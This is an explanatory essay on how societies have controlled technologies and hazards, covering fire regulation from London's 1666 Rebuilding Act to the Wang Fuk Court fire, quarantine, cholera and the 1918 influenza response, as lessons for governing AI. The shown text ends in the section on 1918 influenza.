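# How societies controlled fire, epidemics and nuclear weapons, and what that history says about controlling AI

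## What it means for a society to control a technology

Collective control of a technology is a society's ability to change whether and how fast people develop it, and how they use it. Societies exercise this control through law, institutions, treaties and public pressure. Long before artificial intelligence (AI) revived the question, historians and political theorists were asking whether people can decide together what becomes of a powerful technology, and what past cases can show about this.

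Much public talk about AI assumes that societies cannot control it. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), an article in the magazine Technology and Society, uses the US senator Bernie Sanders as an example. Sanders wants a shorter working week and higher taxes on the wealthy to soften the effects of AI, but he describes the technology as a force acting on people from outside. Technological determinism is the belief that technologies arrive in roughly the same order and form whatever anyone decides. People who reject it often turn to history. Cities learned to manage the risk of fire, states eradicated smallpox, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

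### Fire, epidemics and nuclear weapons

These examples differ in kind. Fire is a technology that people use for heat, cooking and metalworking, so no city could aim to do without it. An epidemic is a hazard, and the technologies involved are the ones people used against it, such as vaccines and clean water, alongside institutions such as quarantine. Hardly anyone has an interest in smallpox continuing, though many people have objected to the cost or compulsion of measures against it. Nuclear weapons are devices that states build at great expense to threaten or destroy, and the governments that would have to accept limits on them are the same ones that wanted them.

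The eradication of smallpox is good evidence that rival states can work together against a common threat, but much weaker evidence that they will give up something each of them wants. Cities had enough fires to learn by trial and error, but nobody can learn that way from nuclear wars. Control also depends on physical facts. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on histories of technology and what they imply for AI, notes that nuclear energy relies on a well-defined set of techniques and on particular materials spread unevenly around the world, and that neither is true of AI.

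### Four outcomes

Someone who claims that a society controlled a technology may mean any of four things.

- Prevention: nobody builds the technology, or it never reaches some group of people, or a hazard disappears. Smallpox no longer infects anyone.
- Delay: people hold off for a time. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) while they assessed the risks.
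- Limits on use: the technology goes ahead, but the law closes off some uses. Britain allowed research on human embryos and banned experiments on them more than fourteen days after fertilisation.
- Less harm from continued use: people carry on using the technology and fewer of them get hurt. Fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined over decades.

A society can succeed at one of these kinds of control and fail at another. Prevention failed for nuclear weapons in 1945 and again each time another state acquired them. Yet Chesterman counts weapons of mass destruction among the better examples of control, because they have largely gone unused and stayed in the hands of states. The success there is in limiting use and in preventing private groups from acquiring the weapons.

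"Less harm" can also leave a great deal of harm in place. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of forty years of environmental and safety regulation, the law professor Parson cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls tightened. A fall of 44 per cent in six years is a large effect, but someone who thinks of control as prevention will focus on the 13,200 deaths that still occurred.

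Delay is harder to judge by itself, because its value depends on how people use the time. After the pause in recombinant DNA research, scientists resumed the work under stricter laboratory rules, so the delay led to an attempt to reduce harm from continued use.

### Who does the controlling

Control is democratic when voters, legislatures, juries, local councils or public movements have a real say in it. Officials and experts can also control a technology among themselves, as they mostly have with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1953, in an essay excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. Secrecy and the need for quick decisions were the obvious obstacles. Dahl (1985) later contrasted democracy with what he called guardianship, meaning rule by people who have the practical and moral knowledge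 to bring about the public good and the virtue to pursue it.

Parson makes a serious case for giving experts more power. He argues that societies that regulate risks before they understand them well will have to keep adjusting the rules, and that technically competent bodies can do that better than legislatures. He accepts that this would mean some loss of accountability and democratic legitimacy.

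Decisions can also be worse when a few experts dominate a field. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* illustrates this with the scientist Kehoe, who was the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. His findings became the basis for a safe exposure threshold that turned out to be wrong. Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, secrecy helped bring about the radiological poisoning of thousands of civilians during the French nuclear tests in Polynesia.

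In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren thinks there is a limit to how far governments could open nuclear policy to the public. She examines secrecy, the concentration of power in the executive and the difficulty of agreeing on nuclear strategy in advance. She concludes that nuclear weapons are not sufficiently compatible with democracy under any view of what nuclear strategy requires.

The political theorist Langdon Winner made a more general form of this argument in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He wrote that with some technologies the initial choice to adopt them is decisive, because no later redesign makes much difference to the pattern of authority that follows. One of his examples was plutonium as a reactor fuel. Once large quantities were in circulation, the risk of theft would give governments a strong case for background checks, wiretaps and informers, perhaps even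 martial law. A legislature that freely voted to approve the fuel could find a decade later that it had weakened its own power to check the executive.

In practice the two kinds of control mix. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, argues in her book *AI Needs You* that citizens of democracies can shape AI, citing the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. Chesterman finds these examples curious, because private interests now drive space exploration, reproductive rights have become one of the most divisive issues in American politics, and the internet's openness also let surveillance tools spread. He also notes that although her account appeals to citizens, it gives much of the credit to a few exceptional leaders. The stronger case for public influence in his essay comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that workers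 in early industrial societies organised and forced the gains from new machines to be shared more widely.

### The collective-action problem

People may fail to control a technology even when they would all gain from controlling it. Suppose two states can each build a dangerous weapon or hold back. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to them on an invented scale, where higher is better and State A's number comes first.

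| | State B holds back | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by building, since it would then be the only armed state. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the standard model of a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off.

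An agreement helps only if it changes these payoffs. Suppose a state loses 2 points when inspectors catch it building. If they catch every cheat, building yields 2 or 0 instead of 4 or 2, and holding back, which still yields 3 or 1, becomes the better choice. If they catch only some, the expected penalty is 2 multiplied by the chance of detection. This must exceed the 1 point that a state gains by cheating, so inspectors must catch more than half of all cheats. With a penalty of 4, they need to catch more than a quarter. Verification (the means by which parties check on each other) and punishment can therefore substitute for one another up to a point, but an agreement with neither leaves the payoffs unchanged.

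Restraint is easier in some situations. If being the only armed state were worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because other countries would cut off trade, A would prefer to hold back as long as B did, and would build only if B built. Each side would then mainly need to know what the other was doing, so inspections might be enough without any penalty. Repeated dealings also help, because a state that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year.

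Cities face much the same problem. A householder who keeps a thatched roof saves money while the neighbours share the risk of fire. But a city government can fine every householder, and sovereign states have no such authority above them. The two parties in the table are also equal, which real parties often are not. Chesterman describes AI as a case where users have an interest in restraint but no leverage, while the companies have leverage but no interest in limiting their profits.

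### The Collingridge dilemma

Unlike the two states in the table, societies facing a new technology usually don't know what every outcome is worth. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this difficulty the central subject of his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can still change a technology's course, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are clear, control has become expensive and slow.

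Knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because they depend on what people build with it, how widely they use it and how they change their habits around it. Society loses control through entrenchment. By the time the harm is clear, firms, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology and will defend it. Collingridge described one way this happens in energy supply, which he called the hedging circle. Planners fear shortages, so they forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast comes true, and building more large stations looks safer than trying smaller ones or saving energy.

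Later writers often cite the dilemma but, as Genus and Stirling show, engage much less with what Collingridge recommended. He wanted societies to favour decisions they could reverse. He judged this by "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also distrusted experts, because they were optimistic and served the large organisations that commissioned their work. He proposed trial and error among groups that shared power, each with a veto. He did not explain how to decide which groups count as affected, or how to make sure that weaker ones have any influence, which is a real gap in a theory of social control.

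Parson thinks that experience refutes only the extreme form of the dilemma, in which control is always either premature or too late. A new machine may cause harm in a familiar way. If it burns fuel, for example, regulators already know a good deal about the smoke. Public agencies can control research at an early stage because they fund so much of it and can withhold the money. Some technologies that nobody fully understands are still manageable because competent organisations run them in a few facilities with several layers of protection.

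Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma at its strongest, but Parson counts it as a success, based on the death tolls from accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is projected to cause no deaths. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, and the United Nations-backed estimate Parson uses projects about 4,000 later deaths from cancer, down from an earlier projection of 10,000. These figures are evidence against the catastrophic expectations of the 1970s, but they don't address Collingridge's complaint that nuclear plants are slow to build, expensive and hard to abandon. Parson himself lists waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons as unresolved.

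Societies have been slower to control a technology when they first had to discover how it did harm, as with smog from car exhaust in Los Angeles, or when the risk depended on how people chose to use a general capability. Parson, writing around 2016, put AI among the technologies whose boundaries are so loose that rules easily miss their target. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* concludes that early choices matter most and warns that the opportunity to set up effective governance may not last. However, acting early means acting on little evidence, so the case for it is strongest when the early rule is easy to undo.

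### Five questions to ask of any case

Five questions help to establish how an attempt at control worked and how much credit it deserves.

1. What made the danger visible? A burning street needs no expert to interpret it. Smog from cars did, and until a chemist worked out the cause in the 1950s, regulators had no clear target.

2. Who had to agree? A city council can bind every householder within its walls, while a treaty binds only the states that join it. The answer also shows whether control was democratic or the work of a few officials.

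3. What could the parties check? Inspectors can find and visit a nuclear power station. Parson's contrasting example is the gene-editing kit, which hobbyists could already buy for about $200 and use at home.

4. What enforced the rule? The answer may be a fine or a prison sentence, but it may also be the loss of research funding, trade or insurance.

5. What would have happened without it? This is the counterfactual, and it is usually the hardest to establish. A harm may have been declining anyway, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

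Luck also makes the counterfactual hard to judge. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year and nobody does anything about it, the chance of eighty years passing without one is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a control worked. Parson makes the same point about the recombinant DNA experiments, which may show that scientists managed a risk responsibly, or that they took a dangerous step and were lucky. Smaller failures help to tell skill from luck, because investigators can see which protections held. Airlines have records of many such failures. For nuclear war the nearest equivalent is the near miss, and governments have often kept those secret.

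## Fire: city rules, insurance and building codes

Medieval European towns were built largely of timber and thatch, and people used open fires for cooking, heating and metalwork. The earliest controls applied to hearths and roofs. Householders had to cover their fires when the evening bell rang, and the word "curfew" comes from the Old French for "cover fire". London banned new thatched roofs in 1212, after a fire that summer burned much of Southwark and the houses on London Bridge. Builders had to use tile, lead, boards or shingles instead. Boards and shingles also burn, and the ban did not restrict timber walls. Four and a half centuries later, most Londoners still lived in timber houses, many with upper floors that jutted out over narrow lanes.

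### The Great Fire of London and the Rebuilding Act

The Great Fire of September 1666 destroyed 13,200 houses, 87 churches and 52 guild halls, according to UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London*. Parliament passed the *Rebuilding of London Act 1666* in February 1667. The Act is dated 1666 because the English legal year then began in March.

The Act required brick or stone for the outside of every new building, though builders could still use oak around ground-floor shopfronts. It allowed only four types of house and matched the first three to the importance of the street. The table gives wall thickness in brick lengths.

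| House fronting | Storeys | Front and rear walls | Walls shared with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-lanes | 2 | 2, then 1½ above the first storey | 1½ |
| Streets and lanes of note, and the Thames | 3 | 2½, then 1½ | 2, then 1½ |
| High streets | 4 | 2½, then 1½ | 2, then 1½ |

The fourth sort was the mansion set back from the street, whose owner could choose the number of storeys up to four.

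Shared walls matter most for stopping fire from spreading between houses, but each neighbour has a reason to wait for the other to pay for one. The Act required whoever built first to put up the whole wall. The neighbour could not build against it until he had repaid half the cost, with 6 per cent interest.

The City also had to widen a list of named streets, and it could widen any passage less than fourteen feet across. Juries set the compensation for owners who lost land, and owners whose houses gained value from the wider street could be made to contribute. The City could keep trades that posed a fire risk off the main streets.

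The City appointed sworn surveyors, each in charge of a district, to enforce these building rules. Two witnesses were enough to convict someone of breaking them. The offender then had to give a bond to demolish or correct the house. If he refused, he went to jail without bail until he had done so, or the aldermen could have the house pulled down. Anyone who moved the stakes marking out the new streets faced a £10 fine or three months in jail. If the offender was too poor to pay, a magistrate could have him whipped in public. Informers could receive up to a third of the fine.

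Parliament also made compliance easier. Judges could cap brick prices and bricklayers' wages, and craftsmen from outside the City's guilds could work on the rebuilding. The rules also allowed exceptions. For example, a water house at Broken Wharf could be timber because building it in brick was supposedly impossible, according to the Museum of London's summary of the later rules.

No peacetime fire has since destroyed the City on anything like that scale. The Act is probably a large part of the reason, although brick was already coming into fashion. Heritage of London Trust's *Houses of Parliament* notes that London adopted such rules later than other parts of Europe. The Act had an advantage few building laws have, because the fire had already cleared the old houses and the City never had to persuade 13,200 owners to tear them down. Southwark, which had escaped the Great Fire and kept its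 timber buildings, lost several hundred of them to another fire in 1676.

### Fire insurance and the first brigades

Fire insurance for houses became a business in London after the Great Fire. The builder Nicholas Barbon opened an insurance office around 1680 and charged 2.5 per cent of the yearly rent for a brick house and 5 per cent for a timber one. The lower rate for brick gave owners a reason to build in it even where no surveyor would check, but it had no effect on owners who didn't buy insurance.

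Insurers also hired men, many of them Thames boatmen, to put out fires, and fixed metal plates called fire marks to the houses they insured. Little evidence supports the popular story that these crews stood by while uninsured houses burned. Doing so would have been bad business, because the fire could easily spread to an insured house next door. For the same reason, every company gained when a rival put out a fire, which made separate brigades wasteful. The main London companies merged their crews in 1833. A warehouse fire in Tooley Street in 1861 cost them so much that they asked the government to take over, and a public brigade replaced theirs in 1866.

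American insurers took a larger part in writing rules. Their trade association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, published a model building code in 1905 for cities to adopt. Insurers had a direct financial interest in preventing fires, and they kept better records of losses than most city councils. But they couldn't make a city change its hydrants, even after the Baltimore fire of 1904, when some crews from other cities couldn't connect their hoses to the local ones.

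### Baltimore in 1904

The Baltimore fire began on Sunday 7 February 1904, probably when a cigar or cigarette fell into the basement of a downtown business. Fire engines arrived by train from Washington within hours, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. More companies came from New York, Philadelphia and elsewhere, some with hoses that fitted and some with hoses that did not (Seck and Evans, 2004, *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*). In all, 1,231 firefighters fought the fire, which burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Only one person died. Nobody knows how many buildings matching hose threads would have saved, but the problem was obvious and simple to fix.

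Hose couplings didn't match because manufacturers patented their own hydrant designs, including the screw threads, to protect themselves from competition. The country had about 600 sizes and variations of coupling. Insurers and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire standards, had called for a common thread before the 1904 Baltimore fire but won little support, even though the fire that destroyed much of Boston in 1872 had already shown the need for one. An early circular from the US government's standards laboratory, now called NIST, cites both fires as proof that couplings should match.

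The NFPA set a standard in 1905, and it is still in force. A hydrant should have hose outlets 2.5 inches wide with 7.5 threads per inch, and a larger outlet for the fire engine's pump, 4.5 inches wide with 4 threads per inch. Adoption was slow:

- By 1914, 287 of about 8,000 cities and towns had fittings that met it.
- By 1917, 897 cities had agreed to adopt it, but only 390 were using it.
- By 1924, the number using it had reached 700.
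- In 2004, Seck and Evans found that 18 of the 48 largest US cities fully complied. Washington was not one of them.

Cities had no reason to want a non-standard hydrant thread, unlike states in the arms race described earlier, which each gain by building weapons. A city that changes its hydrants pays the full cost now for help it may need once in a century, and the benefit depends on what its neighbours have installed. Some cities changed only after a large fire of their own. Oakland, California, still had 3-inch hose outlets in 1991, when a hillside fire killed 25 people and destroyed almost 2,450 houses. Engines from other departments with standard hoses could not connect to Oakland's hydrants. The city then replaced them all.

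The count of 18 makes the failure look worse than it was. About 22 more of the 48 cities had the standard hose outlets and fell short only on the larger one. Fire crews also found a cheaper solution in adaptors, which did most of what the standard was meant to do, as long as crews remembered to bring them. Departments in Maryland, for example, kept adaptors for Washington's hydrants.

### The Triangle factory fire

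On 25 March 1911 a fire killed 146 people at the Triangle Waist Company, which made women's blouses on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in New York. *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*, published by the U.S. Department of Labor, reports that workers on the ninth floor found some exits illegally locked and others blocked by machinery, and that the fire department's ladders reached only the seventh floor. New York already had rules about factory doors, so part of the problem was that nobody had enforced them.

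On 5 April more than 100,000 people marched up Fifth Avenue in mourning while another 400,000 watched. A Committee on Safety, formed earlier at a public meeting at the Metropolitan Opera, lobbied the state legislature for an investigation. A fire had damaged the state capitol a few days after the one at Triangle, and legislators were unusually willing to listen. In June they created the Factory Investigating Commission, led by two of their most powerful members, Robert Wagner and Al Smith.

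The commission could summon witnesses and question them under oath. Over 1911 and 1912 it heard 472 witnesses at 59 public hearings, and its staff inspected 3,385 workplaces. It also investigated dangers other than fire. Its chief counsel, Abram Elkus, thought industrial disease killed more workers than fire and received far less attention. The staff visited 359 chemical plants and found that only 41 had fans to clear poisonous gas and dust.

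New laws followed, starting in 1912. The first item in the commission's list, reproduced in Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020), is the registration of factories, which inspectors need in order to know which workshops exist. Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Factory Laws* records that employers had to keep doors unlocked during working hours and make them open outwards, and that new buildings needed several enclosed fireproof stairways. The Department of Labor credits the commission with 20 safety and health laws.

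Employers fought back after the governor who had supported the commission was impeached in 1913. They called the new code impractical and warned that factories would leave the state. The commission replied in 1914 that it had not found a single manufacturer intending to leave because of the laws. It was defending its own work, but naming one such manufacturer would have disproved the claim. In 1915 the legislature passed several bills to weaken the code. The code's supporters held another public meeting, and the governor vetoed all but one of the bills.

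This is a strong example of democratic control, and voting was only part of it. Most of Triangle's workers were women, who could not vote in New York until 1917. They and their allies had influence through unions, marches and meetings, and through elected politicians who saw that the cause was popular. It is hard to say how many lives the laws saved, because the commission left no before-and-after count of deaths in factory fires.

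### Why fewer Americans die in fires

The figures are better for the whole country. The NFPA counted 7,710 civilian fire deaths in 1978, 3,570 in 1999 and a record low of 2,855 in 2012. By 2024 the number had risen to 3,920, still 40 per cent below 1980, according to the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries*. Eisenberg, in an article for the National Association of Home Builders, reports that deaths fell by almost 60 per cent over the forty years from 1960, and the death rate by more than 70 per cent. House builders have a financial interest in showing that homes are already safe, but the direction of the trend isn't in dispute.

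The recent increase appears in federal figures as well as the NFPA's. The U.S. Fire Administration, a federal agency, counts more deaths than the NFPA (4,371 in 2023, compared with 3,670). In its *Fire Death and Injury Risk*, the trend in deaths per million people rises by 27 per cent between 2014 and 2023.

Smoke alarms are the most popular explanation for the long fall. Fewer than a quarter of households had one in 1977, and NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* puts the share at 96 to 97 per cent in surveys since 2000. Building codes required alarms in many homes, but people also bought them because they were cheap. Sprinklers cannot have lowered the national total for homes much, because few homes have them. TheBigRedGuide, a trade publication, reports that sprinklers control 97 per cent of the fires in which they operate but are installed in only 5 per cent of housing units.

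The National Safety Council gives 7.1 deaths per 1,000 reported home fires in 1980 and 8.9 in 2024. Since deaths per fire rose, the fall in home fire deaths came entirely from fewer reported fires. This complicates the story about alarms, which are supposed to help people survive a fire that has already started. One likely reason for the rise is that alarms also let people put out small fires, such as a burning pan, before they need to call the fire department. Those fires aren't counted, so the fires that are counted are more serious on average. Another likely reason is that some fires have become deadlier. In NFPA's *Home Structure Fires*, the death rate in fires that began in upholstered furniture or bedding more than doubled between the early 1980s and 2013–2017.

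Cigarettes and other smoking materials have recently caused about 5 per cent of home fires but 22 per cent of the deaths. A director at the CDC, the US public health agency, said the decline in home fire deaths had "paralleled reductions in smoking". Governments helped reduce smoking through taxes and health warnings, but they did it to prevent cancer and heart disease. In the 1980s, NIST researchers showed that manufacturers could make a cigarette less likely to ignite furniture, and states later required such cigarettes to prevent fires. Mattress fire standards took longer to have an effect, because people replace a mattress only every seven to ten years.

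*Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed* adds safer space heaters, public education and home visits by firefighters to the list. None of these accounts gives the percentage of the fall that each cause explains, and any single figure for the share due to rules is a guess. In an NFPA study reported by TheBigRedGuide, deaths per 1,000 fires fell in apartment buildings and rose in one- and two-family houses, which have fewer rules. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of the rules, but apartments differ from houses in other ways, including their size and who lives in them, so it suggests that codes save lives without showing how many.

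### Putting out every forest fire

In 1910 fires burned about three million acres in the northern Rocky Mountains and killed more than eighty people, most of them firefighters. The US Forest Service, then a young agency, concluded that it should put out every fire quickly. From 1935 its rule was to have each new fire under control by ten o'clock the next morning.

For decades crews did this well, and the area burned each year fell. But in the dry pine forests of the West, frequent small fires had kept the ground clear. Without them, brush and young trees built up, and a fire that escaped in hot, windy weather could climb into the treetops, where crews could not stop it. Suppression changed the wetter forests much less, because they had always burned rarely and severely. The agency gave up the rule in the 1970s and began to let some fires burn and to light others on purpose. Warmer, drier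 summers, as well as the built-up fuel, have made large fires more common.

The agency judged its success by the number of acres burned each year, which fell while the danger grew. Unlike putting out a forest fire, putting out a kitchen fire does not usually make the next one worse, so the lesson from cities was a poor guide to forests.

### Grenfell Tower and Wang Fuk Court

Two recent fires in wealthy cities show how detailed building rules can fail. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside through combustible cladding that contractors had added in a refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report in September 2024 concluded that every death was avoidable, as DW's *UK* (2024) reports. The inquiry blamed "decades of failure" by central government and the construction industry to look into the danger and act on what they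 knew, according to the summary quoted in ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published* (2024).

The government had warnings before the Grenfell fire. In 2001 a test for the government showed that panels like those later used at Grenfell burned violently, but officials did not publish the result or tighten the rules. In 2009 six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, and the coroner later asked ministers to review the fire safety guidance. They had not finished the review when Grenfell burned in 2017. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise housing.

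On 26 November 2025, a fire spread through seven of the eight towers at Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate in Hong Kong, and killed 168 people. The towers were under renovation, with netting over the scaffolding and foam boards over the windows. Officials had inspected the project 16 times since July 2024, most recently a week before the fire, according to The Japan News' *Hong Kong Fire Probe Reveals Unsafe Netting as Public Mourns* (2025). After the fire, 7 of 20 netting samples failed the safety standard.

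A judge-led committee's findings, published in October 2026, explain why so many inspections achieved so little. *Wang Fuk Court fire report uncovers six major deficiencies in departments* (Lai, 2026) describes how officials gave advance notice of inspections, which gave contractors time to swap non-compliant materials. The Independent Checking Unit, which was responsible for supervising the work, accepted forged netting certificates sent through a messaging app and did not have the material tested. The authorities mishandled 46 complaints from residents about safety hazards, sometimes by referring a complaint back to the firm it was about. The committee's barrister said in a closing submission that the fire alarms and hydrants were also out of service on the day of the fire (*Wang Fuk Court hearing completed*, The Standard, 2026).

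The committee said the contractor and its consultant bore primary responsibility but also faulted four government departments. Complaints about fire hazards "fell into a vacuum", a phrase quoted in The Straits Times' *Who is to blame for Hong Kong's deadly 2025 fire?* (2026).

The government has since announced material testing, random audits, a ban on combustible exterior materials and a requirement that large estates renovate their blocks in phases, according to The Standard's *Govt unveils sweeping reforms after Wang Fuk Court fire inquiry*. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *HKSAR housing chief resigns over deadly Wang Fuk Court fire* (2026) that the government will also replace the Checking Unit and that rigging bids for building work could bring up to ten years in prison.

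Hong Kong's public had much less room to press for these changes than New York's had in 1911. The government notice *Fire committee to keep existing form* (2026) records the committee's decision not to become a statutory commission of inquiry. Critics feared that without statutory powers it might not establish all the facts. The Irish Times' *Hong Kong leader apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026) reports that the authorities warned of severe punishment for anyone who tried to politicise the disaster. Even so, the city's leader apologised and the housing minister resigned. Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong leader apologises for deadly Wang Fuk Court fire* (2026) quotes a resident who lost his wife and thought this was not enough. Officials can correct rules after a disaster without democracy, but residents have a better chance of being heard before a disaster if they can embarrass officials. Even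 in a country with free elections and a free press, though, Grenfell residents' complaints about fire safety did not prevent the fire there.

### When trial and error works

Cities learned from fire because each disaster was local and survivable. When Baltimore burned, Washington and Philadelphia were unharmed and could send engines. Afterwards, firefighters and insurers across the country could study what had gone wrong. London lost most of the City, but it still had a Parliament to pass the Rebuilding Act and a coal trade it could tax to pay for public buildings.

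Having many separate towns also helps a country learn faster. Suppose each of 8,000 towns has a disastrous fire once in 500 years on average. The country then has about sixteen such fires a year, and a town can learn from hundreds of them before it has one itself. If one fire could destroy all 8,000 towns together, no town could learn from earlier fires or get help from its neighbours. Anyone using fire as a model for AI or any other technology should first check whether a single failure could do damage everywhere at once.

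Even when the condition holds, people still have to act on what happened elsewhere. Oakland had not changed its hydrants 87 years after the Baltimore fire. Contractors in Hong Kong wrapped occupied towers in combustible material eight years after Grenfell, and city officials had the London inquiry's final report for more than a year before the Hong Kong fire.

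## Epidemics to 1980: quarantine, clean water and the end of smallpox

Medieval cities had no cure for plague, so they tried to keep infected people out. After the Black Death reached Sicily in 1347, some city-states posted armed guards on the roads and threatened to execute anyone who crossed the guarded line, according to *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*. Some shut out merchants, and some shut out Jews and people with leprosy.

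Ragusa, now Dubrovnik in Croatia, depended on trade and could not afford to close. On 27 July 1377 its Great Council ordered travellers from plague areas to spend 30 days in a restricted place outside the city before entering. *The Old Port of Dubrovnik* (2002) describes the decree as a way to protect trade as well as health. *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era* recounts that residents who visited the isolation area, and anyone who took food in without the Council's permission, had to stay there for 30 days as a penalty.

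Other ports copied Ragusa and lengthened the wait to 40 days, and quarantine takes its name from *quaranta*, the Italian for forty. Strictly, quarantine separates people who seem healthy but may have caught a disease, while isolation separates people who are already ill. Ragusa's 30-day wait was long enough for an infected traveller to develop symptoms of plague, but it did little about the rats and fleas that also carried the disease ashore.

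### The sanitary conferences

By the nineteenth century each European state had its own quarantine rules, but cholera had spread across the continent despite them. Merchants bore most of the cost of quarantine and pressed their governments for international action, as *The globalization of public health* describes. Delegates first met in Paris in 1851 to standardise the rules for cholera, plague and yellow fever. They drafted a convention, but hardly any state ratified it, and there was no binding agreement until the seventh conference, in Venice in 1892.

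Trade caused much of the delay. Britain had the biggest merchant fleet and traded heavily with India, where cholera was always present, so its ships would have lost the most time in quarantine. Mediterranean states were closer to the danger and wanted stricter rules. There was also the same collective-action problem as before, because a port that relaxed its rules alone could draw ships away from neighbouring ports while exposing those ports to disease.

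Delegates also disagreed about how cholera spread, and many doctors blamed foul air or local filth. The scientific dispute was real, but it was convenient for governments that disliked quarantine, because nobody could prove them wrong. Their position became harder to defend after the German bacteriologist Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883 and 1884. Even then, the 1892 convention covered only cholera on ships using the Suez Canal, and it spared healthy ships a long wait.

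### Hamburg and Altona in 1892

Cholera broke out in Hamburg in August of the same year. City officials feared for trade and took about a week to announce the outbreak. The epidemic killed about 8,600 people there, or 13 in 1,000. In neighboring Altona, it killed a little over 300, or about 2 in 1,000.

Both cities drank from the river Elbe. Hamburg took its water from above the city, where the river was fairly clean, and did not filter it. Altona took its water from below Hamburg, where the river carried the sewage of nearly 800,000 people, but filtered the water through beds of sand. An 1893 report in *The Book World of Medicine and Science* describes a street on the boundary where cholera was rampant in the houses with Hamburg water, while the houses on the Altona side had no cases.

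This comparison is close to an experiment. People on the two sides of the street had the same weather and much the same housing, and Altona's water was dirtier before filtering, so the filter is the obvious explanation. Cholera later returned suddenly to Altona, and investigators traced the outbreak to a filter that had frozen.

The London doctor John Snow had argued since 1849 that cholera patients passed on something that multiplied in the gut, as he set out in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*. In 1854 he compared houses in the same London districts that bought water from two different companies. Over seven weeks, houses supplied from a sewage-filled stretch of the Thames had 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses, compared with 37 for houses supplied from upstream. Hamburg had this evidence for decades while its leaders argued over the cost of a water filter,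 which the city opened in 1893.

A city could build waterworks, charge for the water and protect everyone it supplied, without a treaty or any change in how people behaved. Clean water also protected against more than one disease. Albany, New York, averaged 85 typhoid deaths a year before it began filtering water from the Hudson in August 1899, and had 24 in the following eleven months, according to *Water Filtration in America* (1901). The city had 71 typhoid deaths in the first seven months of 1899, so the disease was not already dying out.

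### What American cities did about influenza in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 550,000 people in the United States. No effective vaccine or drug existed, so cities closed schools, banned gatherings and isolated the sick.

In *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, Markel, Lipman and colleagues compared 43 cities over 24 weeks. They used newspapers and health reports to work out when each city imposed and lifted school closures, bans on public gatherings, and compulsory isolation or quarantine. They measured a city's response time from the day its weekly death rate from influenza and pneumonia passed twice the normal level, so a negative number means the city acted before that day. The table gives some of their figures, with excess deaths per 100,000 people.

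| City | Response time (days) | Days with measures | Deaths in first peak week | Deaths over 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | −11 | 73 | 90 | 452 |
| St Louis | 1 | 143 | 30 | 358 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 53 | 131 | 807 |
| Philadelphia | 8 | 51 | 250 | 748 |
| Denver | 9 | 151 | 55 | 631 |
| Grand Rapids | 17 | 62 | 15 | 210 |
| St Paul | 35 | 28 | 56 | 413 |

Cities that acted early generally did better. The median early city had 68 deaths per 100,000 in its first peak week, 46 per cent fewer than the median late city's 126. Overall, the median early city had 451 deaths per 100,000, 22 per cent fewer than the median late city's 580. But Grand Rapids acted late and had the lowest death rate of all 43 cities.

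Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, studied 17 cities and a longer list of measures, and found much the same pattern. Peak death rates were about 50 per cent lower, and total deaths about 20 per cent lower, in cities that acted early with several measures. The difference in total deaths was probably smaller because people who avoided infection in October could still catch influenza when the schools and theatres reopened. Lipsitch told CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007) that the main benefit of delay was time to develop a vaccine, but no vaccine was coming in 1918.

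The strongest correlation in Markel's study (−0.74, where −1 is a perfect inverse match) is weaker evidence than it looks. It is between response time and the number of days from a city's first measure to its peak. Suppose measures did nothing and every city peaked 20 days after deaths took off. A city that acted on day 1 would record 19 days to its peak, and a city that acted on day 15 would record 5. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how the interval is measured. The correlation between response time and total deaths, which doesn't have this problem, is 0.37.
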